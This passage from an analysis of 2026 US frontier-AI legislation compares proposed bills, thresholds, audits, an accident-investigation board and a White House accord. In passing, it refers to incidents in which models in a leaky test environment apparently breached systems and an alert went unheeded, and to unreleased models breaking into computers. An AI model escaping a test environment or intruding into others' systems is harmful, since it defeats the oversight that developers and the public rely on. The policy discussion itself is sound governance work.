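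Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the earlier draft the best federal framework yet, but thought its sweeping override would make it do more harm than good (Bullock 2026, in *Congress Should Do Something*). The revision won over some doubters. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called the new version the strongest safety proposal to date and praised its narrower override (statement carried by Capitol Releases).

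Other safety groups oppose any federal limit on how far state AI laws can go. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others sent Senate leaders a letter demanding, at a minimum, binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (ARI (2026)). The FRONTIER Act goes a long way towards meeting the first two demands but does not meet the third.

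Congress would replace the state duties with ones that are stronger on paper, but a future administration might not enforce them. State attorneys general could sue under the federal Act, but their cases would have to stop if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations. An administration friendly to a developer could sue first and settle cheaply.

### Should the law cover companies or models?

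In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers as companies. Ball worked on AI policy in the Trump White House that year, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

They think training compute is a poor guide to danger. A developer can make a model more capable by giving it longer to reason, or train a small model on a large one's answers. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also catches smaller and smaller companies. And many risks come from how a company behaves, including how it guards its weights and what it does with unreleased models. Rules that apply when a particular model goes on sale handle these risks poorly. They suggest choosing which companies to regulate by their annual spending on AI research and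 development, with $1 billion as a possible threshold.

The Hugging Face breach supports the point about behaviour. Several models took part, and the failures included a leaky test environment and a poor response to an alert. Certifying any one model as safe would not have fixed either failure.

Take three invented companies, and compare a rule based on compute (more than 10^26 operations) with one based on spending (at least $1 billion over three years):

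| | Aspen | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
| AI spending over three years | $400 million | $12 billion | $11 billion |
| Revenue over three years | $30 million | $6 billion | $20 million |
| Covered by the compute rule? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Covered by the spending rule? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duties under the FRONTIER Act | Basic | None | Basic |

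Aspen is a start-up that has trained one big model. Birch is a large company that keeps each training run just under the compute threshold and gets its results in other ways. The compute rule covers Aspen but not Birch, and the spending rule does the reverse.

Cedar spends heavily on research and sells almost nothing. Both simple rules cover it, but the FRONTIER Act's audits don't, because they apply only to developers with high revenue as well as high spending. The revenue requirement is a mistake, since an unreleased model can break into other people's computers whether or not its developer has customers. The bill also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so they couldn't respond if smaller training runs became dangerous.

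A spending rule would have to specify what kind of AI counts, because a car maker could spend $1 billion on self-driving software that poses none of these risks. The rule could also miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept some of that risk to spare start-ups. Wills's supervision proposal combines the two approaches, using a compute threshold to decide which companies officials should supervise.

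### The Senate's bills

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Energy Department to test frontier models. In mid-September 2026 they were pressing for a vote on their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which dates from September 2025, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The department would have to set up a testing programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and a company that didn't comply would owe at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

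The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights, and a developer that refused to take part couldn't release the model. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that handed everything over could still release a model that did terribly in the tests. The department would report to Congress and propose permanent rules, including options for controlling superintelligence that go as far as nationalisation. The bill has no clause overriding state laws.

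Blumenthal wants the testers to look for threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That is a lot for one programme to cover. The Energy Department knows how to handle dangerous secrets because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, but it has no obvious expertise in labour markets.

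Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act in July. It would let the National Security Agency examine frontier models before their release. Developers would have to register each model and hand over its weights at least 21 days beforehand. A company that didn't would face fines of at least $100,000 a day while the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards laboratory.

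Warner's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This avoids the problems of defining it by compute, but a company may not know whether the law covers its model until it has tested it. The security agency would also hold copies of the most valuable American models, which foreign spies would want to steal. The bill's 21-day period, like the 30-day review in June's executive order, would never begin for a model that its developer doesn't plan to release.

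In September, Warner and Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, proposed a separate bill that would create an AI Safety Board. Schatz wants Congress to write safety rules before something "horrifying" happens (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). After *Trump v. Slaughter*, dividing the board's power among several members would probably do little to keep politics out of its decisions.

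Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune, both Republicans, drafted an AI safety bill that they had not yet published. Sources said it seemed to have the best chance of passing in 2026, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described what is apparently the same draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The talks then stalled over disagreements with Anthropic, according to a Punchbowl report cited by Newsquawk.

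### Anthropic's own draft

In June, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. By October it was privately circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the text on the 16th.

Safety advocates complained that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

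The critics' concern about evaluators is justified, because without licences a developer could hire whichever firm asked the fewest questions, and nobody could bar that firm from evaluating AI developers.

The court requirement is easier to defend. After the June letter, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, and federal judges can issue a temporary order within a day. But officials would need persuasive evidence by then, and if the developer held most of it, the officials might lose in court even when the danger was real. A sensible compromise would let the Secretary act first and require a judge to review the order within a few days.

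The reply dealt only with state laws and did not settle whether Anthropic's draft meets the test the company set in June. A company that wants a rigorous law in exchange for overriding state laws has to show that its proposal is rigorous.

### An accident investigator

All these bills focus on whether companies follow rules. In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a body with a different job, a National Algorithms Safety Board modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American plane crashes. The NTSB works out what caused an accident and recommends changes. It can compel evidence, but it can't fine anyone, ground a plane or rewrite a regulation. Under its rules, its investigations don't determine blame, and by law its reports can't be used in lawsuits for damages.

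In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in mid-air, but nobody died. Within about a month, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that four bolts had been missing when the plane left Boeing's factory. In its final report in 2025, the NTSB blamed Boeing's poor training and oversight of its workers, and faulted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was responsible for overseeing Boeing. The FAA had grounded similar planes at once, which the NTSB had no power to do, but a regulator is unlikely to be as frank about its own mistakes as an independent investigator.

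An AI board would complement an enforcement agency such as the FTC. The FTC needs to know whether OpenAI misled its customers, while a board could ask why sensible engineers saw an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, even if nobody broke the law. Other developers could learn from the answer, which might be a confusing dashboard or too many false alarms. The board would have to publish its findings, whereas the FTC may close its case without explanation. Engineers might also speak more openly to the board, as pilots do to NASA.

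AI accidents are in one respect easier to investigate than plane crashes, because investigators could rerun the same model hundreds of times in a sealed copy of the same test, changing one thing at a time. They would need the developer's models and logs, so the law would have to require companies to preserve both after an incident.

The NTSB relies on manufacturers and airlines to supply experts to its investigations, though it doesn't let them send lawyers. An AI board would depend on developers even more, since few outsiders understand the developers' systems. It would also have to choose its cases, because it couldn't investigate tens of thousands of incidents.

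The United States set up a similar body for hacking, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese break-in to officials' email. But it had no subpoena power and no statute protecting it, and in January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American telephone companies. An AI board would need a statute and the power to compel evidence.

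The board would not replace a regulator. If it told OpenAI to halt tests after a certain kind of alert, OpenAI could refuse. In aviation, the Transportation Department must reply to the NTSB's recommendations, and the FAA can turn them into rules. No agency has that power over AI developers.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, and leaves room for later legislation (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). President Trump called it "almost like a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (*Media Monitor*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,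 summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would not be fined or lose a licence. It might lose government contracts or annoy the president, but those consequences depend more on politics than on what the company did. The FTC might have a deception case if the company had advertised its compliance to customers, but it would be much harder to pursue a company that quietly did less than it had promised the president.

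The record of such promises is mixed. Researchers led by Jennifer Wang used public evidence to score 16 companies on the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about half, and most companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights. Some may have had good security that they didn't describe publicly, but outsiders couldn't tell, which is a fairly serious problem for an agreement that relies on trust.

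On 4 September, three state legislators who wrote AI safety laws had asked for a stronger commitment than the accord. Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois wanted the companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, with independent checks that they were doing so (Capitol Releases' *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026)). The accord promises audits, which could be useful, but a developer that kept its auditor away from the records would owe nothing under it, whereas it could owe $1 million a day under the FRONTIER Act.

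| Proposal | Who examines developers | Who can stop a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors and licensed reviewers | Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Developers choose their own reviewers |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Nobody, if the developer takes part in testing | No pass mark |
| Warner's July bill | National Security Agency | Nobody directly, but releasing a model without early access brings daily fines | Early access depends on a planned release |
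| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without licences | A court, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Nobody vets the evaluators |
| Accident board | Independent investigators | Nobody | Companies can ignore its advice |
| White House accord | The companies and their auditors | The companies | No penalty for breaking it |
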